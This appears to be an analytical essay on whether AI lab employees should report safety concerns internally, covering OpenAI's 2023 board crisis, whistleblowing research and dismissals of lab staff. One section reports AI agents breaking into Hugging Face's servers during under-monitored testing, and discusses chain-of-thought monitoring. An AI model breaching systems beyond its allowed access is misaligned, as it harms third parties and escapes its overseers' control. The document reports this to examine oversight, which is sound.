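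- OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without that body's review, after Altman told the directors that the model did not need one.

Ruth's missing weapons test is closest to the last of these. Sutskever had written in his memo that Altman lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, a senior executive with legal responsibilities, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed a review. But Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and in 2025 he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Murati has since supported the core of the story under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth.

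Altman disputes the general charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Some of the examples could have an innocent explanation, since a chief executive has to decide every week what is important enough to mention. A false statement that lawyers had approved skipping a safety review is harder to explain that way.

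### From the dismissal to the return

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The four directors vote to dismiss Altman and tell him by video call. They make Murati interim chief executive and remove Brockman as chairman, and he resigns from the company. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return, and the board begins to discuss it. |
| Sunday 19 November | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's office and Murati tries to bring him back. The board replaces her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. |
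| Monday 20 November | Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. Staff publish a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigns, and 745 of about 770 employees eventually sign. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The two sides agree that Altman will return under a new board. |
| Wednesday 22 November | Altman is chief executive again. |

In its public statement, the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and he described their conduct as "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).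 McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

Over the weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. He thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these. The directors also talked briefly with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about this and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

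The staff letter made the board's position almost impossible, and Microsoft's offer made the letter credible because it promised every signatory a job. Employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. As an invented example, consider an engineer who had not seen the memo and whose shares would be worth $1 million if OpenAI survived and nothing if it collapsed. If she put its chance of survival at 90 percent with Altman and 30 percent without him, his return would raise the expected value of her shares by $600,000, whatever she thought of his honesty.

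The signatures are therefore weak evidence that the staff thought Altman had been candid. Sutskever signed three days after voting to dismiss him. Murati also signed, and was the first to do so according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever explained at the trial that he feared the instability would destroy the company. He and Murati could both sign without believing that the complaints were false.

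Under the agreement, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a short summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. The firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It also found that the old directors had believed removing him would ease the company's management problems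 and had not expected to destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether the directors were right, although people often treat it as an acquittal. A board may have good reason to replace a chief executive it cannot trust even when nothing obliges it to.

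OpenAI has not published a written report of the findings. Altman later recalled that new directors had received oral briefings on them, though someone involved disputes this. When the company announced the outcome, he rejoined the board along with three new directors, and OpenAI promised a whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors. An employee who had given evidence to the investigators could see that the company had looked into the matter, but could not check how it had treated her evidence.

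Toner and McCauley publicly defended Altman's dismissal in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", and they objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the review's conclusion. They had once thought OpenAI's structure might let it govern itself, but they now believed that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they called for government regulation.

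Taylor and Summers replied a few days later that they did not accept these claims. They wrote that the review had considered ample evidence from both women and had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They said they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. In response to the complaint about ChatGPT, they pointed out that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

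The point about ChatGPT is good, since nobody in November 2022 expected the product to become so important. The new directors' account of Altman's candour is less useful, because they had just restored him to his job and he had every reason to be open with them. The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Toner and McCauley complained that Altman made it impossible for the board to know whether a product was dangerous, so they did not need to show that any product was. Sutskever had also complained about safety, at least in general terms. Piedmont Exedra reported that he accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

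On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misled his directors. The trial testimony is still valuable because the witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could question them. But the lawyers who called these witnesses wanted to show that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and the witnesses were recalling events from two or more years earlier.

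### Did the channel work?

The internal channel worked in the sense that the complaint reached people with the power to act, and they took it seriously. Sutskever approached directors who were independent of Altman. They listened, asked for evidence, kept the discussions secret and did what Sutskever thought appropriate. Few employees who complain about a chief executive get that far. The complaint also had effects that outlasted Altman's return, including the investigation and the hotline, and Altman was off the board for almost four months.

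But the crisis is good evidence only that a board will listen to its own chief scientist, and much weaker evidence about whether it would listen to an engineer like Ruth. Sutskever was a director himself, and Murati was one of the company's most senior people. Even Sutskever testified that he had not interacted frequently with Toner or McCauley in 2023. An engineer in Ruth's position would probably have had no contact with them, although a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, did get a memo about security to some directors that year. The company promised a hotline in 2024, which suggests that it saw a gap.

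The complaint was also unusual because Sutskever and Murati were asking the board to judge whether a person had been honest over several years. Nobody asked the board to stop a particular launch or order a particular test, so the events do not show how the directors would have handled such a request.

### Why the decision did not hold

If a reporting channel works only when its decision lasts, the board failed as one. The directors had every formal power they needed, and no shareholder could vote them out. They lost because the people whose cooperation they needed could leave together. Murati said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to restore order after the dismissal, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese report *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

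The directors could have refused to give way, and Toner's reply to the executives suggests she was at least willing to consider the consequences. But letting OpenAI collapse would not have stopped the work, because most of its staff would have gone to Microsoft. Microsoft already had a licence to the technology, and Nadella testified that its first responsibility was to its own shareholders. The directors would have kept their authority over an almost empty company and lost what influence they had over the research. A board with no duty to investors could still lose to them because the people who knew how to build the models were free to resign, and the board's legal control covered only the organisation.

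Any lab whose staff hold valuable shares, and whose competitors would gladly hire them, could face the same revolt as OpenAI if its board dismissed a popular chief executive. A different legal structure would not prevent this, because even trustees who can replace directors, as Anthropic's can, have no power to stop engineers from leaving.

A board that has to reverse its dismissal of a chief executive may still have power over other matters. Dismissing the chief executive is the hardest decision for a board to enforce. Staff are unlikely to resign together because the directors delayed a launch for a week to run a weapons test that the company had promised, and many would probably approve of the delay.

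### How much was poor process?

Perhaps the directors simply handled it badly. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested that the directors talk to several people, but he didn't know whether they had done so and recalled no discussion about it. He also misjudged the staff, testifying that he hadn't expected them to cheer but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way. Nobody warned Microsoft, and the directors appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

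He said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that a secondhand claim is "an invitation for further investigation". A more experienced board might have hired a law firm in October, interviewed Murati and Kwon, agreed on a successor who supported the decision, and told Nadella an hour before the announcement. It could then have given the staff a few verified examples. The false statement about legal approval would have been a strong example, because it concerned a safety review and the board could have checked it against what the lawyers had said.

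A more thorough inquiry would have been difficult because every additional interview increased the chance that Altman would hear about it, and OpenAI's own chief scientist had told the directors that Altman would find a way to end it. The secrecy that made the process poor was partly a response to the conduct they were investigating. The board could have put Altman on paid leave for a few weeks while lawyers questioned witnesses. He would have had a chance to answer, and the directors would not have had to defend a final decision with evidence they had not finished checking. The staff might have revolted over a suspension too, but it is harder to threaten to resign over an inquiry than over a dismissal.

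Better preparation would have mattered most if it had kept Murati and Sutskever on the board's side. They knew the evidence, and the staff trusted them. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and did not realise that she was the wind. If Murati had told the staff on Friday what she later said under oath, many of them might have hesitated to sign. But the share sale and Microsoft's need to protect its investment would have remained. Poor process probably explains why the board lost so quickly and completely. It is much less certain that a careful board would have won, and a single case is not enough to tell.

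The crisis is relevant to other boards too. Directors of AI labs are often part-time, depend on the chief executive for most of their information, and have rarely dismissed one before. A board that has never prepared for such a dispute is likely to improvise, as OpenAI's did.

### Does an employee still have to tell the board?

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 don't prove that telling a board is futile, at least when an employee wants something the directors can order without a fight. Ruth wants a test, which the directors can require, and those events give her no reason to think such an order would fail. If she can reach an independent director before the launch, the internal-first condition still requires her to try before she goes to a newspaper.

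Her position would be different if the only adequate remedy were to remove the chief executive, for example because he had repeatedly hidden failed tests from the board. She should still tell the directors, since they may not know, and a regulator will want to hear whether they did. But she need not wait for them to succeed in removing him. If they try and fail, or tell her privately that they agree but are afraid to act, she has exhausted the board as a channel for that remedy.

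An employee does not have to tell the whole board. Sutskever left out the two directors he was complaining about, and he still used the channel. For the purposes of De George's condition, informing the independent directors counts as informing the board. However, she should not use a disappearing email as he did. It protected him against a leak, but an ordinary employee may later need to prove what she reported and when, and she is unlikely to have several lawyers holding copies. A dated letter in which she separates what she saw herself from what she heard from others, and names who could confirm each fact, would also spare the directors some of the trouble that Sutskever's memo caused.

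Who sits on a board matters as much as its formal powers, and that can change within a week. An employee who had confided in Toner or McCauley on 16 November would have found by the end of the month that neither could help her. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. The jury also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella discussed new board members. But Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, who have both said that the old board invited them. An employee in December 2023 with a complaint about Altman that could wait should probably have taken it to Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale. The board has changed again since then, and its safety committee can halt a release, so the events of 2023 don't settle whether an OpenAI employee today should approach the board.

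## How often does internal reporting work, and how often is it punished?

Sutskever sat on the board, so he could complain directly to fellow members who had the power to dismiss the chief executive. Most employees who report a problem have only a manager, a hotline and perhaps a compliance department. Researchers have studied what happens to these employees, mostly in hospitals, care homes, government offices and ordinary companies, but almost no comparable research exists for AI labs.

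### A thousand calls to a British advice line

Public Concern at Work, a British charity, ran a confidential telephone line for people unsure how to raise a concern. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, 2013) coded the advisers' notes on 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010, recording whom each caller had told, how management had responded and what had happened to the wrongdoing. In 868 cases the caller had already raised the concern at least once, and in the other 132 the caller only intended to.

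The notes did not cover every point in every case. Where they described what the employer had done about the wrongdoing, the results were these:

| Attempt | Nothing done | Investigation the caller did not trust | Investigation the caller trusted | Wrongdoing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (637 cases) | 74% | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Second (309 cases) | 63% | 12% | 19% | 6% |
| Third (71 cases) | 44% | 18% | 34% | 4% |

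Someone whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to ring an advice line, so internal reporting may work more often than these dismal-looking results suggest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 employees each report a problem and their employers fix 600 of the problems. If 5 percent of the employees whose problems were fixed and half of the others call the line, the callers will include 30 people whose report worked and 200 whose report did not. The success rate among callers would be 13 percent, although the true rate was 60 percent.

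The notes also end at the caller's last call, when an employer might still have been deciding what to do. The charity learned the eventual outcome in only 39 cases. The wrongdoing had stopped in 21 of those, or 54 percent, compared with 6 percent in the table, but people who stay in touch with an advice line for that long may not be typical either.

### Trying again

*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) traces the order in which callers in the 868 cases approached people. About half started with their line manager, another 22 percent with higher management, and only four callers with the media. About 56 percent raised the concern more than once. Of the 142 who tried a third time, 60 percent were still reporting internally. Callers tended to look for a more independent person at each step rather than give up on the company after one refusal.

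More employees got a trusted investigation on later attempts, but this doesn't show that reporting again improves an employee's chances. Those who gave up early may have had weaker evidence or less serious concerns. Later reports also went more often to regulators and other outside bodies, which did better than managers at every stage.

Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted a result as positive if the caller trusted the investigation or the wrongdoing had stopped. First reports had a positive result for 11 percent of callers who told a line manager, 20 percent who told higher management, 38 percent who used specialist channels such as compliance, and 53 percent who went to regulators. The last two figures come from only 21 and 19 cases. Vandekerckhove and Phillips argue that reports become effective once the organisation no longer controls whether the concern counts as legitimate, but they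 also cite three North American field studies by Marcia Miceli and Janet Near that found no significant difference in effectiveness between internal and external reports.

The regulators' advantage was also mostly in starting investigations. None of the 19 first reports to a regulator had stopped the wrongdoing by the time of the call. Ruth has a week before her lab's launch, so she could get an investigation she trusts and still see the model released.

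The order of the steps also affects anonymity. Most callers to specialist channels had already told someone else, usually a manager, who could then guess who had prompted the investigation. If Ruth wants to stay anonymous, she should use the hotline before asking her manager about the missing test.

### What company hotlines record

Hotline records include the successful reports that an advice line misses. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX, the firm whose software Anthropic uses for anonymous reports. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

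*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same researchers, gives effect sizes for an earlier version of the study. Companies with hotline use higher by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between companies, had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 6.9 percent fewer over three years. Their settlement costs over three years were 20.4 percent lower. The researchers found no sign that heavier hotline use led to more reports to regulators, so encouraging internal reports does not seem to make staff more likely to report externally.

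Companies with more internal reports face fewer fines and lawsuits, and the usual explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them. That is plausible, but well-run companies may both attract more reports and get into less trouble for other reasons, which would fit the finding that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. The researchers also could not read the reports, so they could not check whether a particular warning had prevented a particular lawsuit. Fines and lawsuits measure only what misconduct costs the company, so they miss cases where a lab takes a serious risk with other people's lives and is neither fined nor sued.

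Few of the reports resembled a warning about a dangerous product. About 55 percent concerned human resources issues such as harassment and discrimination, 8 percent concerned workplace safety, and less than 1 percent concerned accounting.

More recent figures come from the supplier itself, NAVEX, whose *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees and upheld 44 percent of those it investigated. A lab with 4,000 staff that matched the median would receive about 66 reports a year, most of them probably about colleagues' behaviour. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days to 28.

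The 44 percent measures how often companies upheld complaints, so it doesn't show how often reporting worked. A company can uphold a complaint and do little about it, although NAVEX found that the share of upheld complaints that led to no action was the lowest in five years. A company can also wrongly reject a sound complaint, since it is judging itself. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes how two employees of MiMedx, a medical company, reported in 2016 that it was recording revenue improperly. The company denied it and sued them, but a later internal investigation found misconduct. If MiMedx had logged the complaint as unfounded in 2016, it would have appeared in the hotline statistics as a false alarm.

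### How common is retaliation?

Estimates of retaliation vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different numbers. Public Concern at Work found that employers had dismissed 24 percent of callers after a first report, counting only the 297 who described a response from management. Those 71 dismissals are about 8 percent of all 868 callers who had raised a concern. Vandekerckhove and Phillips counted responses somewhat differently, and their figures work out to about 11 percent. On either count, roughly a third of the 868 described some reprisal after the first report, including demotion, suspension, harassment and loss of access to email or information.

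Even these lower figures may be too high for employees in general, because people tend to call advice lines when they are in trouble. They may also be too low for the callers, since advisers may not have recorded every reprisal and some employers had not yet reacted. Seniority offered little protection. Among callers who described a response to their first report, 35 percent of managers had lost their jobs, compared with 23 percent of unskilled workers.

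Surveys of ordinary employees avoid the advice line's bias. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner notes that in the US National Business Ethics Survey, the rate of retaliation against people who reported misconduct stayed a little above 20 percent for several years. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative, which runs the survey, later published much higher US rates of 44 percent for 2017 and 79 percent for 2020. Changes in the questions, or in what employees regard as retaliation, may explain part of the rise, since employers are unlikely to have become nearly four times as vindictive in less than a decade. Neither 20 nor 79 percent is a reliable estimate of an individual employee's risk.

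Companies uphold a much smaller share of retaliation complaints than of other complaints. In NAVEX's data, they upheld 16 percent of retaliation complaints in 2025. To uphold one, the company has to decide why a manager gave someone a bad review or moved her to another project, and the manager can usually offer an innocent reason. The other 84 percent of complaints were therefore not necessarily false. Nor does the 16 percent measure how many people who report suffer retaliation. NAVEX warns that a company with few retaliation complaints does not necessarily have a low risk of retaliation.

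People who expect retaliation may never report. In a survey of Canadian federal employees, 45 percent of those who had stayed silent about inappropriate behaviour gave fear of reprisal as a reason, and 54 percent thought that speaking up would make no difference. A company could therefore lower its measured retaliation rate by scaring the employees it would punish into not reporting.

### Do people who go outside suffer more?

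*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. It found that external reporting was associated with more retaliation than internal reporting, and that circumstances at work, such as how supportive a supervisor is, predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did.

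The first finding seems to support reporting inside first, but it may be weak evidence of how reporting outside affects a particular person. Many people who report externally have already reported internally and met with hostility. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite the Australian researcher Rodney Smith, who suggested that retaliation after a late external report may simply continue what began inside.

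Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people report at fair companies, which punish 10 percent of them, and 100 report at hostile companies, which punish 50 percent. Going outside the company doesn't change anyone's risk. Only 10 people at the fair companies go outside, because most get a good answer, while 60 at the hostile companies do. In the combined data, 31 of the 70 external reporters (44 percent) suffered retaliation, compared with 29 of the 130 who stayed inside (22 percent), so going outside would appear to double the risk.

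The advice-line cases leave it unclear whether reporting to a regulator reduces retaliation. Public Concern at Work concluded that it lowers the chance of dismissal. None of the callers who had gone to a regulator first and described management's response had lost their jobs, but judging by the percentages, there were only about seven of them. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found no significant difference in retaliation between reports to regulators and reports to other recipients.

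Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also found that personal and workplace characteristics were more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they did. This limits what we can learn about actual reporting from studies that ask people to imagine finding misconduct. An engineer who says in a survey that she would go to the board may behave differently when the chief executive is waiting for her launch approval.

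### The successes nobody counts

About three-quarters of recipients of SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to resolve the matter internally, though the agency's count has also included employees who understood that a supervisor already knew of the violation. This is good evidence against the idea that most external whistleblowers never gave their employer a chance to respond.

The share of SEC award winners who first reported internally does not show that internal reporting usually fails. If a company corrects its accounts after an employee complains, she has nothing to take to the SEC and does not appear in its figures. That share could therefore be three-quarters whether companies fix nine in ten of the problems their staff report or only one in ten.

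Failures can also go unnoticed, because an employee with a valid concern may accept a false assurance and nobody will ever learn that she was right. When the Future of Life Institute assessed eight AI companies in 2025, it could count only publicly known disputes over whistleblowing or retaliation. It found no new ones at Anthropic or OpenAI since the previous edition a few months earlier, and no record of any at the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. A company could have a clean record because it gives every concern a fair hearing or because its employees are afraid to speak.

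### What insiders at AI labs have said

The best direct evidence on lab staff comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former employees. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. But AIWI heard enough good things about at least one company's system to think it might work fairly well.

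When AIWI launched its campaign for published policies in 2025, it did not say how many people it had interviewed or how it had found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group probably worry more about retaliation than their colleagues do, and those who trust their manager may see no reason to take part. The interviews show that some insiders distrust their channels, but not whether a tenth of staff do or most. They also cover what people expect employers to do, which can differ from what employers actually do. The British callers who feared a particular response were more likely to fear dismissal than to be dismissed.

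A better survey would draw a random sample of employees and contractors from each lab and let them answer anonymously. It would ask whether they had seen something that worried them, whom they told, what happened, and how it affected their work. It would also need to include former staff, since a survey of current staff would miss people the lab had dismissed and people who had resigned in frustration. Labs could also publish how many safety reports they receive, how long they take to answer them, and how many lead to a change. None of the major AI companies published such figures when AIWI began its campaign.

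### Fraud and disputed technical risk

Transparency International's *Organisations that hear their people earn their trust* cites a 2024 global study in which 43 percent of detected fraud cases were uncovered by tips, three times as many as by internal audit, the next most common method. This gives companies a good reason to listen to their staff, but it doesn't show how often a tip leads to the detection of fraud, which is what an employee deciding whether to report needs to know.

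Fraud also differs from many dangers at an AI lab because it breaks a known rule, and invoices and bank records can usually prove it. Ruth's missing weapons test is fairly similar to fraud, because the lab promised to run it and an investigator can find out whether it did. A colleague who accepts the test results but thinks the model is still too dangerous to release has a much harder case, because no document would let a hotline investigator uphold or reject his complaint. He can therefore learn almost nothing from the 44 percent figure.

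The closest equivalent among the British callers may be the 19 percent with what the researchers called ethical concerns, such as abuse of position or manipulation of research. These concerns were often ambiguous, and callers who persisted with them were more likely to lose their jobs. Public Concern at Work suggested that employers are more willing to dismiss someone when the concern is ambiguous or falls outside the whistleblowing law. That can't be the whole explanation, because callers with workplace safety concerns, which are usually more concrete, were also dismissed more often. Only 12 of the 1,000 callers worked in science or technology.

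The speed of an internal channel also matters. In 86 percent of the British cases the wrongdoing was recurring or the risk was continuing, so an employer who acted after two months still protected future patients or customers. A slow channel may also be good enough when a lab can withdraw a faulty product from its own servers. It may be useless once thousands of people have downloaded a model's files, because the lab can't recall them.

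### Which figures can an employee use?

The evidence informs some parts of Ruth's decision much better than others:

| Question | Nearest figure | Its use to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| How long will an internal report take? | A median of 28 days to close a hotline case | Good enough to show that she must ask for an answer before the launch |
| Whom should she tell? | More positive results from higher management, compliance and regulators than from line managers | Some reason to choose an independent recipient, though the samples are small |
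| Will the lab punish her? | About 8 to 11 percent of advice-line callers dismissed after a first report | A rough warning, from different industries and an unrepresentative group |
| Will an internal report work? | Wrongdoing stopped in 6 percent of advice-line cases; 44 percent of hotline reports upheld | Very little, because the figures measure different things in differently biased samples |
| Is the model dangerous, and how much harm would a leak do? | None | None |

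The fourth question matters most in deciding whether an employee may skip a channel. In the earlier worked example, reporting internally first was better if it had more than about a 19 percent chance of success. An employee who took the 6 percent as her estimate would skip internal reporting, and one who took the 44 percent would report internally first, but neither would have good grounds for her choice.

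Averages are more useful as a check on extreme beliefs. Companies uphold a large share of reports, so managers don't always ignore them, but some callers suffered reprisals, so even a sincere employee has something to fear. Beyond that, facts about Ruth's own lab should count for much more. If she can find out who investigated the last few times a colleague questioned a missing test, and whether the lab then ran the test, she will have better evidence than two million reports about other companies.

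## What has happened to AI lab employees who raised concerns inside?

An employee who wants to know how her lab treats internal reports will probably start with the people it has dismissed. There are few public cases, and most come from OpenAI. OpenAI may punish more critics than other labs, or it may just have more former employees willing to talk.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

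Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and algorithms. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. According to his account, relayed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, human resources told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board.

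In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK reported that, after an internal investigation, the company accused both of leaking, but that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He also said that OpenAI had questioned him before the dismissal about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done during the board crisis.

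Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had cited the memo as the reason it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he took to the board led to his departure. thezvi concluded that the company seemed to treat the raising of any concern as a threat. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since someone investigating a leak has an ordinary reason to ask about loyalty.

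The earlier warning is more useful to other employees than the dismissal because, if Aschenbrenner described it accurately, OpenAI disciplined him for the internal report alone, with no leak involved. De George's third condition would have required him to go to the board before going public, but human resources treated going to the board as an offence.

### Disputes over ChatGPT and Grok

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the radio station KFGO. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

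The order of events does not show who is right, because safety executives object to products as part of their job, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check OpenAI's stated reason, because the evidence concerns a colleague with his own claim to privacy.

A similar dispute led a former xAI engineer to sue in 2026, alleging that the company ended their employment because they had raised concerns about Grok, its chatbot. The complaint gives only the engineer's version, but a lawsuit can produce much better evidence than public statements. If the case goes far enough, the engineer's lawyers can demand internal messages and question managers under oath. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, used the same process against OpenAI, which added sworn testimony to the public record of the 2023 board crisis.

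### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cited The New York Times.

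The executives reportedly put the launch schedule first, without disputing the danger. Hugging Face bore part of the risk but had no say in the decision. The two employees could reasonably have treated the response as a final refusal from those executives, though the board's Safety and Security Committee might have answered differently.

Later events support the warning. On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitoring system, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Engineers who build a monitor after an incident know what to look for, so a system built in the spring might have done worse. Still, this is the best public example of an AI lab's executives hearing a sound internal warning and carrying on. It bears on whether reporting works and is not evidence of retaliation.

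### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang helped lead the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. According to Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal said the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems open to outside scrutiny.

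OpenAI reportedly began the investigation to find the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site. On 1 September the site published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve performance while making its reasoning harder to see. Free Press Journal reports that the security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI found that some chats with him used disappearing messages.

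A week after the dismissals, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the article and said they had no motive, because it had undermined their own attempt to get several companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo, an allegation OpenAI had never put to them.

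Korbak, Wang and Balesni each give a different account of the reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports what Korbak and Wang said OpenAI had told them. Balesni's account comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
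|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that the company was still writing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies. He consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

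OpenAI has given a single explanation for all three dismissals, saying on 1 October that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but has not published the details.

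OpenAI could be right that the three researchers broke its procedures even if they leaked nothing. Constantin reports that they deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. An employee who kept every secret could still break a rule by discussing authorised work on a private app, and disappearing messages might violate a record-keeping policy whatever they contained.

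The main disagreement is over whether the procedures were clear. OpenAI says they were, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Dated copies of the policies would do much to settle this. Wang's account should be easy to check, because the IT department should have a record of her request and the executive should have her message.

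OpenAI dismissed three people on the same day for what they say were three different reasons, which is odd. One leak inquiry may have turned up several unrelated breaches, or the company may have wanted the group gone and looked for a reason in each case. Balesni believes something like the second explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

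### The part played by METR

METR is an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and it published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was its technical point of contact at OpenAI. He says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation when it answered Forlini, and Korbak, who says he was given the reason only orally, has no written notice to support his account.

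Reporting to an evaluator the company has invited is hard to classify as internal or external. METR is outside OpenAI, so telling it about a danger is an external report. But OpenAI had asked METR to look for problems and had assigned Korbak to help, so he did not have to exhaust internal channels before answering its questions. OpenAI's permission covered discussing the breach, but perhaps not everything else he knew. If a METR researcher had asked him about an unreleased model's design, he would have needed to check whether he could answer.

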